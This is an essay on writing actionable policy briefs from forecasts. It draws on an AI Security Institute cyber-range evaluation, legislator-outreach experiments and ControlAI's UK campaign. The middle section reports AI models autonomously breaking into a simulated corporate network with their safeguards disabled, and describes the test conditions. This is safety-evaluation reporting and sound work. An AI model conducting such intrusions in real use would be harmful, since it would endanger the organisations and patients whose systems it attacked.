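The British government has run a forecasting tournament on a website called Cosmic Bazaar since April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use it to estimate the probability of events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a particular date. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, though only about 200 took part regularly each month. INFER (2023), an American forecasting platform, announced that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by early 2023 and was comparing its forecasts on science and technology with INFER's. The Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of software to combine forecasts on "high priority questions". This suggests that someone in government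 wanted to continue forecasting, but none of these sources identifies a decision that a forecast changed.

The American platform has closed, according to a notice on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website, which is now a read-only archive. The platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and moved to RAND in 2024. Several thousand people contributed to it. RAND wanted it to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on US policy questions, according to the Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024).

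American intelligence agencies had earlier failed to make much use of crowd forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) considered five possible reasons. Analysts and leaders may doubt that the forecasts are accurate, find the platforms hard to use, distrust algorithms they don't understand, or see little use for precise probabilities in foreign policy. Analysts may also gain nothing professionally by including the forecasts in their reports. A better record would help with doubts about accuracy, but it wouldn't give analysts a professional reason to use the forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a new programme that would forecast the effects of possible interventions and add the results to briefings that leaders already receive, which would at least bring the forecasts closer to a decision.

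Outside government, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public what they expect from AI. The second International AI Safety Report, which governments sponsor, included forecasts from the institute. The best-known AI forecast to reach a senior politician is probably *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of superhuman AI within three years. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. It may have changed how Vance thinks about AI, but he is not known to have chosen any policy because of it. Events had moved at about 75% of the scenario's pace by July 2026, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

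A forecast can also lose detail when British officials present it to a minister. Intelligence analysts normally write "unlikely" or "probable" instead of a percentage, because a number might look more precise than the evidence allows. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out a "yardstick" that ties each term to a range of probabilities, so that everyone understands the words in the same way. But the yardstick uses "highly unlikely" for anything from 10% to 20%. A minister would read that an attack on hospitals was highly unlikely with or without the programme, and would not see the five-point difference that justifies spending £40 million.

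## Writing a brief that can be acted on

The forecasts for the hospital programme would fit on two lines. A health secretary also needs to know what to approve, what it costs, what a cheaper option would achieve and how much to trust the numbers, all in a page or two.

### The Swift Centre competition

James Newport ran a competition in writing documents of this kind. The Swift Centre launched it in February 2026 and promised registrants five forecasts by its professional team, with the reasoning behind each. The forecasts covered the next 18 to 24 months, and their subjects were AI agents that work with little supervision, job changes in UK finance and IT, a crash in AI markets, G20 countries' decisions on weapons that operate without human control, and biological threats that chatbots could make easier to carry out.

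Entrants acted as advisers to a Secretary of State, the minister in charge of a UK department. Each chose one forecast, considered its causes and uncertainties, and explained any disagreement with it. They then filled in a template that Newport had modelled on the advice such ministers usually get. It started with background, followed by up to three options, which could include doing nothing. Entrants gave the risks and costs of each option and a way to carry it out, such as a new law or a meeting at an international event. They ended with a recommendation and their reasons for it. The template was to be three pages long at the launch, but Newport later described it as four.

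The Swift Centre kept its questions fairly broad so that entrants could interpret the impact of each event for themselves, which left them much of the hardest work. Someone who wrote about a market crash received a probability that it would happen, but still had to estimate how it would affect a particular country and how much each option would help. Newport's account of policy involves two predictions, one about the future and one about the intervention, and the professionals supplied only the first.

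The competition drew 29 submissions, and its judges had experience in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy in Britain and the United States. Newport singled out four entries, whose titles, listed by the Swift Centre, differ in how much they would help a busy reader. "Managing India's Exposure to an AI Semiconductor Market Crash (2026–2027)" names the country, the danger and the period, so officials can tell at once whether it concerns them. Another title ends with "The Case for a Sovereign Offensive Capability Pipeline", which is hard to read but does reveal the recommendation that a country develop its own hacking tools. "UK Defence Doctrine on Autonomous Weapons Systems" identifies a document that the Ministry of Defence could change but doesn't indicate what the change would be. The fourth, "Preventing LLM-attributed biosafety outbreak fatalities",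 states an aim that nobody would oppose, and a minister would have to read on to learn what to approve.

The competition shows that volunteers can turn someone else's forecasts into finished policy advice in about five weeks, from the start of March to the 6 April deadline. It doesn't show that such advice works better than a literature review, because nobody wrote reviews of the same five subjects for comparison. The judges' grades are evidence of what experienced readers consider good advice, but the judges had no decision to make. Entrants also had far longer than 48 hours and didn't need approval from a finance team or another department.

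Newport promised to circulate the best entries among contacts in think tanks, funding bodies and government departments. In April he was planning to work with the highest-rated authors to get their advice to relevant decision-makers, so his announcement is not evidence that any official used their advice. His second aim, which doesn't depend on ministers, was to let people who had finished an AI safety course try the work before taking another. He helps to teach such courses for BlueDot Impact and finds that those who finish often ask what to do next.

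Part of Newport's own argument suggests that the format may matter less than he hopes. He criticises think tanks' policy papers for being overcomplicated, attempting too much and running to dozens of pages. But he also says that think tanks' influence often depends on how close they are to power. His example is the Centre for Policy Studies in London, which has written the same type of report for years but is far more influential when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government. If a minister adopted one of the competition's entries, it would be hard to tell whether the four-page template had helped or whether Newport's introduction was the main reason.

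### A finding to build on

A real test result makes a good exercise because its limits matter as much as its headline. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports on the hardest *cyber range* AISI had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must break into, and Zero Energy represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had left a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to find. It left none in Zero Energy because it wanted to see whether models could discover a route for themselves, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

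The network had separate sections for corporate work, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models began on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for it. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator's account in the research section. AISI gave them only this goal. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

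| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes out of 12 is a strong result, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. Constantin's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), uses the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A brief should use the median time and cost, because a minister will assume any unlabelled figure is typical.

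Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, which gave them roughly the advantage of an attacker who already has a foothold. AISI also tested the models without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies in public use.

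Other features of the test may have made the models look less capable than they are. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve it. The network's small size could have made the test harder, because there were fewer routes in, or easier, because there was less to explore. An official therefore can't discount the result just because the test was artificial.

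*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, found that the earlier Astra model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so the two organisations evidently mean different things by the word. Many hospital networks are presumably weaker than the best-defended targets in either test, and a health secretary would care more about that than about how "hardened" is defined.

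Evidence of what criminals are doing bears more directly on hospitals, and it changed quickly in the autumn. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). They didn't need Astra, so a brief that relied on the AISI result alone would suggest that the danger to hospitals depends on OpenAI's safeguards, when much of it probably doesn't.

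### The brief, part by part

Suppose an official writes to the health secretary on Wednesday 2 December, the day after AISI published its result, and needs an answer by Friday. The findings from AISI and the NCSC are real, but the hospital programme, its costs and the forecasts are the invented ones from earlier sections. The brief starts with the request.

> Please agree by Friday 4 December to spend £40 million on securing hospital computers against cyberattacks. The supplier's price expires that evening, and a later start would leave hospitals exposed for longer.

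The first sentence gives the action, the amount and the date, so a reader who stops there still knows what the official wants. The second explains the deadline, because the minister's private office might otherwise move the request to the following week.

Next comes the finding.

> On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model had broken into a simulated company network with strong security in all 12 attempts, without human help and at a typical cost of $168. But no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, and the testers had switched off its safeguards, so the test doesn't show that criminals could do this to a hospital. However, the National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks that exploit known weaknesses.

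The limits belong in the same paragraph as the result because people will copy that paragraph into speeches and other briefs. The official has chosen the three limits that most affect what the result means for hospitals. The missing security fixes and the Windows feature can go in an annex, along with the technical report and any literature review. A departmental scientist who doubts the finding will want all of these, but the minister probably won't.

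The forecast then gives the probability of the event with and without the programme.

> We asked five forecasters for the chance that a cyberattack will force at least ten NHS trusts in England to cancel non-urgent operations for a week or more during 2027. Their median answer was 20% without the programme and 15% with it. Without the programme, individual answers ranged from 6% to 60%.

Without the range, the health secretary might think the five people agreed. The official should also attach the date of their answers. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer, and Thesis9 reports that it repeatedly raised its own forecasts of AI's hacking ability during 2026. A forecast from the summer would therefore need replacing.

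The options fit in a small table, with one assumption stated underneath.

| Option | Who would act | Cost | Average loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No new money | Hospital trusts, from existing budgets | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| B. Offline backups of patient records | NHS England, by the end of January | £5m | £40m | £35m |
| C. Full security programme | NHS England and trusts, by the end of June | £40m | £100m | £60m |

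> These figures assume that a major attack would cost £2 billion.

Somebody at NHS England will ask what "full security programme" means. On the day of the result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. The programme could pay for both, but hospitals may struggle to install fixes that quickly because staff can't switch off a scanner or a patient monitor whenever one arrives.

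It could also use AI to find weaknesses before criminals do. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several advanced models to search a test version of their own research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that let an attacker impersonate other users. A similar search of ten hospital networks would be a definite piece of work with a start date, unlike a recommendation to "strengthen resilience".

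The recommendation compares the chosen option with the next best one.

> We recommend option C. It costs £35 million more than option B and should prevent about £60 million more in losses on average.

Compared with doing nothing, the full programme is worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above 8%. Compared with option B, the backups, the threshold is higher. The backups prevent a tenth of the £2 billion loss and the full programme prevents a quarter, so the extra £35 million prevents a further 15%, or £300 million, if an attack is coming. Dividing 35 by 300 gives a threshold of about 12%. Between 8% and 12%, the full programme is worth its cost, but the backups are the better purchase.

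> We are moderately confident. Option C is clearly best on three of the five forecasters' estimates, about equal with B on one, and worse than B on one. Option A is not best on any of them. We are least sure how much damage the programme would prevent.

"Moderate" would mean little without the sentences after it. To write them, the official works out which option is best under each forecaster's estimates. For example, Forecaster B expected the programme to cut the chance of an attack from 12% to 9%. That gives a net gain of £20 million for the full programme and £19 million for the backups, which is nearly a tie. Forecaster A put the chance of an attack at 6%, which gives a net loss of £20 million for the full programme and a net gain of £3 million for the backups. A minister who learns that no forecaster's estimate supports doing nothing can rule out that option and spend the remaining minutes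 on options B and C.

The last part sets out what would change the advice.

> We would recommend option B instead if new evidence put the chance of an attack below about 12%, or if the programme would prevent less than about 19% of the damage rather than 25%. The AI Security Institute plans to test models that start outside the network. If they fail, we will ask the forecasters again within a week.

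AISI does plan to test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold, so the results should show how much the router mistake helped. Without a specific test or number, this part of a brief tends to become a noncommittal promise to "keep the situation under review".

The brief, including the table, is under 450 words and fits on one page. The official left out a fourth option, waiting for a study, because at a 20% chance of an attack, waiting for even a free and perfect study would gain less than the full programme. The author's name, telephone number and any financial interest in the suppliers should go at the foot of the page.

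### Stating uncertainty in words and numbers

Some departments would replace the brief's percentages with words, but readers interpret the same words very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

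The British intelligence yardstick is meant to prevent this.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The ranges have gaps between them, so analysts don't have to argue about whether something is 20% or 21% likely. In the hospital decision, however, the 8% threshold falls in a gap and has no term. "Highly unlikely" sounds like a reason to do nothing, and it covers both 12%, where the backups are about as good as the full programme, and 20%, where they are clearly worse.

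The yardstick only works if readers know that it applies. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in NCSC's annual review, describes AI as "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile actors want and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If "unlikely" is used in the yardstick's sense, there is a roughly one in three chance that AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals, which few ordinary readers would guess. NCSC's *Cyber chief* has a headline about the UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but the headline doesn't indicate how likely this is. A minister could reasonably read this as a near certainty or as a serious warning about something that may not happen.

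"Cannot rule out", which OpenAI used in August to describe Astra's hacking ability, is even worse. It suited a company whose rule required precautions before it was sure, but if an official copied it into the hospital brief, the health secretary couldn't compare the risk with any threshold.

In survey experiments reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the probabilities stated either as numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is encouraging, given the common worry that decision-makers who see a number will trust it too much and act rashly. But if numbers make people want more information, they could also delay urgent decisions, so a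 brief that uses them should also state the consequences of waiting.

When the professionals in the same experiments had to estimate probabilities themselves, asking for numbers made them more overconfident, and the effect was largest for those who were worst at estimating. So an official with an hour left to write a brief shouldn't invent a percentage to seem rigorous. It would be better to use estimates from people with a record in forecasting, or to say that nobody has made an estimate and give only the threshold.

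There is also good evidence that expressing probabilities in words loses real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and other colleagues analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. When they rounded the forecasters' numbers to match common verbal terms, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, accuracy consistently fell. Many of the forecasters were practised tournament participants, though, and the last few percentage points of an amateur's estimate may carry no information. In the hospital brief, 20% is about as precise as five people can be, and 19.6% would imply precision they don't have.

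A sensible compromise is to give the number first and add the official term where the department requires it. "One in five" may help readers who dislike percentages. The author should also state the probability separately from the confidence in it. A 20% estimate based on decades of hospital records would barely change after one new report, but one based on five people's judgment on a single day might be 35% a week later. A minister who has to defend the decision will want to know which kind of estimate it is.

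### Faults and how they show

Newport complains that much AI policy writing combines a review of technical capabilities with high-level suggestions that avoid the hardest parts of implementation. An author can find this and several other faults by checking a draft for particular kinds of sentence.

| Fault | How it shows in the hospital brief | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No ask | "The government should take AI-enabled attacks seriously" | Name the action, amount and date |
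| Wrong reader | The health secretary is asked to delay a model's release | Ask for something within the reader's powers |
| Exceptional figure | "AI can break into a company in five hours for $50" | Use the median and label it |
| Hidden limits | The setup error appears only in the annex | Put it beside the result |
| Vague risk | "Criminals could attack hospitals" | Give a probability, an event and a deadline |
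| Missing rival | The full programme is compared only with doing nothing | Compare it with the backups |
| Nobody to act | "Improve resilience across the sector" | Name who starts, and when |
| No way to change course | "We will continue to monitor developments" | Name the result that would change the advice |

An author who has worked on a draft for days will overlook some of these. A colleague who knows nothing about the subject can help by reading the page once, putting it down and explaining what the minister must decide and why the cheaper option isn't enough. If the colleague can't explain both, the minister probably won't be able to either.

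Faults in the assumptions are harder to find, because a brief can look complete without the information a reader would need to notice them. The hospital brief has such a fault. All the gains in its table depend on a major attack costing £2 billion. If the true figure were £1 billion, the full programme would gain £10 million on average and the backups £15 million, so the recommendation would be wrong even if every forecast were right. The official should have added to the last part that option B is better if a major attack would cost less than about £1.2 billion, and should have asked someone at NHS England where the £2 billion came from.

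## Getting the brief read and discussed

An official's submission has a guaranteed place in the minister's box, but a researcher outside government with an equally good brief must first get someone to open an email or agree to a meeting. Software can record opens and clicks, so researchers have been able to test this step in large experiments, mostly on US state legislators because there are more than 7,000 of them.

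### Emails to 7,300 offices about AI policy

One of these experiments was about AI policy itself. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report working with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The email contained a story, expert information or only some background on the think tank, and it presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics.

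One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Another was about the growing competition between the United States and China. The expert emails gave neutral facts and linked to a fact sheet. The background email was the control and linked to the think tank's website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on the links, registration for the webinar and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff add in an article for a London School of Economics blog that this was true regardless of the legislator's party.

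Their summaries give these increases but not the absolute rates, so it isn't clear how many more offices engaged. If 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%, or one extra office for every 59 emailed. If 20% had engaged, the same increase would mean one extra office for every 15 emailed.

Offices engaged more in well-resourced legislatures, and also in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Resources vary widely, with some state legislatures meeting for only a month a year and others having many full-time staff. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most but are harder to reach. Resources and existing AI laws weren't randomly assigned as the emails were, so something else about the well-resourced states, such as a large technology industry, could explain part of the difference.

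The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI policy was still a novelty. Several states have since passed AI laws, so their legislators may be less curious. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reports that the subject has also become more partisan. An email about the ethics of AI might therefore no longer do equally well with both parties.

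None of the six emails contained a forecast or a set of options, so the experiment can't show whether Newport's kind of advice attracts more readers than a review. The results do count against the idea that legislators ignore technical information unless it is presented as a story.

### From the inbox to the brief

Another experiment followed legislators a little further and gives absolute rates. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed state legislators in March and April 2021 about child abuse and other childhood traumas that damage mental health. Each email linked to a one-page policy brief and offered a consultation with the lead researcher. The results for the first email follow.

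| Step | Legislators | Share of those who received the email |
|---|---|---|
| Received the email | 6,509 | 100% |
| Opened it | 1,220 | 18.7% |
| Clicked the link to the brief | 208 | 3.2% |
| Asked for a consultation | 16 | About 0.25% |

About five in six people who opened the email never opened the brief. The brief was already one page long, so shortening it would hardly have helped. A researcher who wants a member of parliament to ask about hospital security should therefore put the £40 million, the deadline and the forecast in the email itself.

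Purtle and colleagues also varied the evidence. Some legislators received national figures on childhood trauma, others figures for their own state, and a third group received state figures plus what child abuse cost the state's public services. Each email's subject line matched the evidence in it. In the first round, 22.8% opened the email that mentioned costs, compared with 18.5% for national figures and 14.9% for state figures alone. But mentioning costs made no difference to how many people clicked through to the brief.

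Only Democrats opened the email about costs more often than the one with national figures (28.4% versus 19.3%). Republicans opened these two at about the same rate (17.4% and 17.8%), and were less likely to open the one with state figures alone (11.3%). Yet in a 2017 survey legislators, and especially Republicans, had rated economic evidence and local data as extremely important. Legislators' stated preferences about research seem to be a poor guide to which emails they open.

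The differences are less certain than the large sample suggests. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators wouldn't forward different emails to one another, but legislators from the same state tended to behave alike. After a standard correction for this similarity, the 6,509 legislators in 50 states provide about as much information as 180 unconnected people. When the researchers accounted for this, the advantage of mentioning costs was no longer statistically significant. They recorded openings with an image hidden in the email, which couldn't show whether a legislator or a staffer had opened it.

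Many organisations run simpler tests. In a talk hosted by Quorum, which sells software for contacting legislators, a speaker explains how to send two emails with identical text but different subject lines, such as "substance use research" with and without the name of the office. Both go out at the same moment so that the time of day can't affect the result. In the talk's example, 23% of recipients opened one version and 21% opened the other. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would require sending each version to about 6,700 offices, so a think tank that emails a few hundred people will mostly be choosing between subject lines by luck.

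Email may also be becoming a less effective way to reach legislators. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes an experiment in which Cornell researchers sent more than 32,000 constituents' messages to about 7,000 state legislators. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the messages written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. If anyone can now produce thousands of convincing emails, legislators' offices have good reason to pay less attention to each one.

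### Different readers and different briefs

Legislators differ in what they want from a brief. *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials* (Smith, Mazzucca and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2012 survey in which 862 state legislators rated 12 features of research. About 61% gave the highest priority to research being understandable, and the same share gave it to research being unbiased. Timing came next at 58%, followed by brevity at 55%.

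Smith and colleagues then sorted the legislators into four groups. The largest, at 36%, wanted short, readable research with information on cost-effectiveness, which is close to what Newport recommends. Another 25% wanted almost everything on the list. About 9% cared most about relevance to their constituents and about hearing from someone they trusted. The remaining 30% gave few features high priority, so a better brief may do little to reach them. A looser definition of "high priority" produced three groups, so the boundaries aren't firm.

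The hospital brief would suit the largest group of readers as it stands, and its annex would suit those who want everything. Adding a sentence about the local hospital would help readers who think first of their constituents. One package can hold all of this, so the author doesn't have to guess which kind of reader will open it.

A trial by Brownson and others, summarised by Smith and colleagues, compared briefs that opened with data or a story and focused on the state or the local area. Readers' preferences depended on their job, age, education, party and ideology, and staffers often disagreed with legislators and with one another. A researcher who asks one friendly staffer which version is better will therefore mainly learn that staffer's own preference.

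Stories may reduce a reader's support even when they get an email opened, and data on opens and clicks won't show this. Penn State researchers found that emails with personal stories may be better at catching lawmakers' attention (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*). But *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021), a study of messages to state legislators about public spending on childcare, found that stories could reduce legislators' support. A story about one hospital might get the email opened but leave the reader thinking that the problem is for that hospital's managers to fix.

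### Meetings with congressional staffers

A researcher gets much more time in a meeting than through an email, but a cold email can be enough to get a meeting. Before holding 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in 2023, Orpheus sent a short mass email to people who worked on technology policy. It included a point or two about the Center for AI Safety and mentioned that Orpheus was working on a response to a government request for comment. Orpheus was impressed by the number of replies and doubted that an email on another subject would have led to so many meetings.

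In the dialogue, Orpheus and hath discuss how Congress had few settled views on AI and seemed eager to learn. Orpheus wasn't sure how long this would last. Staffers have perhaps 100 priorities, so Orpheus thought it useful just to keep reminding them of an idea. A reader objected that other people are promoting most of those 100 priorities too, and that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. The reader thought Orpheus had been right to value the relationships more than the repetition.

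The number of meetings is therefore weak evidence of influence. García Martínez, who briefed UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, makes a similar point about British politeness and recommends looking at what people do afterwards. Someone who introduces a colleague, offers to sponsor an event or signs a public statement has given up at least a little time or reputation.

### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

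ControlAI wants governments to prevent the development of *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities. It had no contacts among UK parliamentarians when it began approaching them in December 2024. García Martínez first looked for members with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than expected. Those who agreed to a briefing got 45 minutes, three times as long as Newport's official has to read a brief. García Martínez followed up relentlessly with people who didn't answer and reports that nobody was angry, though anyone who was annoyed could have kept ignoring the emails.

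The briefings relied heavily on other people's authority. García Martínez showed parliamentarians a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction, along with the names of the Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs who had signed it, instead of making the claim personally. News articles also helped, and members often asked to keep them. Politicians who support a campaign have to explain why in their own words, so García Martínez avoided technical detail and preferred lines that are easy to repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built."

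The request to sign a statement came at the end. The statement repeated the experts' warning about extinction, said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and called on the UK to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Unlike the hospital brief, it contained no options, costs or probabilities.

By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. In their evaluation, lgonza and a co-author count 125 parliamentarians who had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff worked on the UK campaign. Across all countries, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to Andrea (2026), who works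 there.

The evaluation also reports that about 48.5% of politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. This rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting started. If all 160 meetings had been with different politicians who didn't already support the campaign, about 78 of them would have signed after a meeting, and roughly 47 of the 125 signatures would have come some other way.

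The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could mean the briefings improved, but signing also became safer as more colleagues did it, and members briefed early had longer to decide. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since García Martínez doesn't mention leaving anyone out.

### What the signatures show

Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI wrote to all UK lawmakers, and about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed by May 2026. That 7% is a better guide than 48.5% to how many of the others would sign if the campaign could brief them.

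There was also no control group, so it isn't clear how many would have signed without a briefing. AI was in the news constantly during these 16 months, and some members might have come to support regulation anyway. ControlAI could have invited a randomly chosen half of the list first, then compared how many in each half had signed a few months later. Such experiments are feasible with in-person briefings. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer explains that he randomly chose which bills to brief roughly 75 US state legislators on.

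The evaluators aren't independent either. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They disclose this, and also that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a count of signatures.

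They compared the campaign with eight others to judge whether 125 was a large number, and placed it at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The campaign looks more ordinary among those that report MPs separately.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
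| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press, and the Big Ask had a much larger staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. Both campaigns also dealt with subjects MPs already knew about. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk.

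The evaluation classes ControlAI's request as demanding. The warning about extinction was unusual for a politician to endorse, but the only policy in the statement was one the governing party had already promised in its manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the government. "Binding regulation" also leaves open who would regulate which models and how, so members who would disagree about every detail of a bill could all sign.

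Meetings still seem a far more efficient way to gather signatures than emails from the public. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with about five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with roughly two meetings per signature.

### New clause 12

Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and the campaign then moved to legislation. On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment, new clause 12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft it, and 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it with him. Computer Weekly described it as an AI "kill switch".

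The text appears in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days of giving it.

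Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown. But under the clause, regulations only "may" create these powers, so a government could decline to set up the shutdown system even after Parliament passed it. The power would presumably also be of little use against a model running in another country. A separate duty is firmer, since the minister would have to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

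MPs debated the clause on 16 June, alongside more than a dozen others on subjects from election security to foreign-owned suppliers. By 14 August the bill had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords, and peers were proposing new AI amendments. UK Parliament's list of amendments (2026) includes one from Baroness Kidron to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers chatbots. The campaign had got a drafted power debated in the Commons, but the bill that might contain it was not yet law.

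Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. He used a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States have also proposed a ban.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter asked for much more than the original statement, so signing it is better evidence of conviction. The government replied that the bill was not the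 right approach. The bill's next debate was due on 13 November, but a backbench bill that the government opposes has very little chance of becoming law.

ControlAI went from no contacts to a named bill and a letter from former ministers in 21 months, but Burnham's government still declined. Interested backbenchers can put a subject on the agenda and force ministers to respond, but in Britain ministers usually decide.

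### Who else is in the room

AI companies spend much more of their effort on those ministers. lgonza and a co-author searched official records from October 2024 to December 2025 and counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the industry or its supporters. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, about five a week. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in the same period, and none at that department. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

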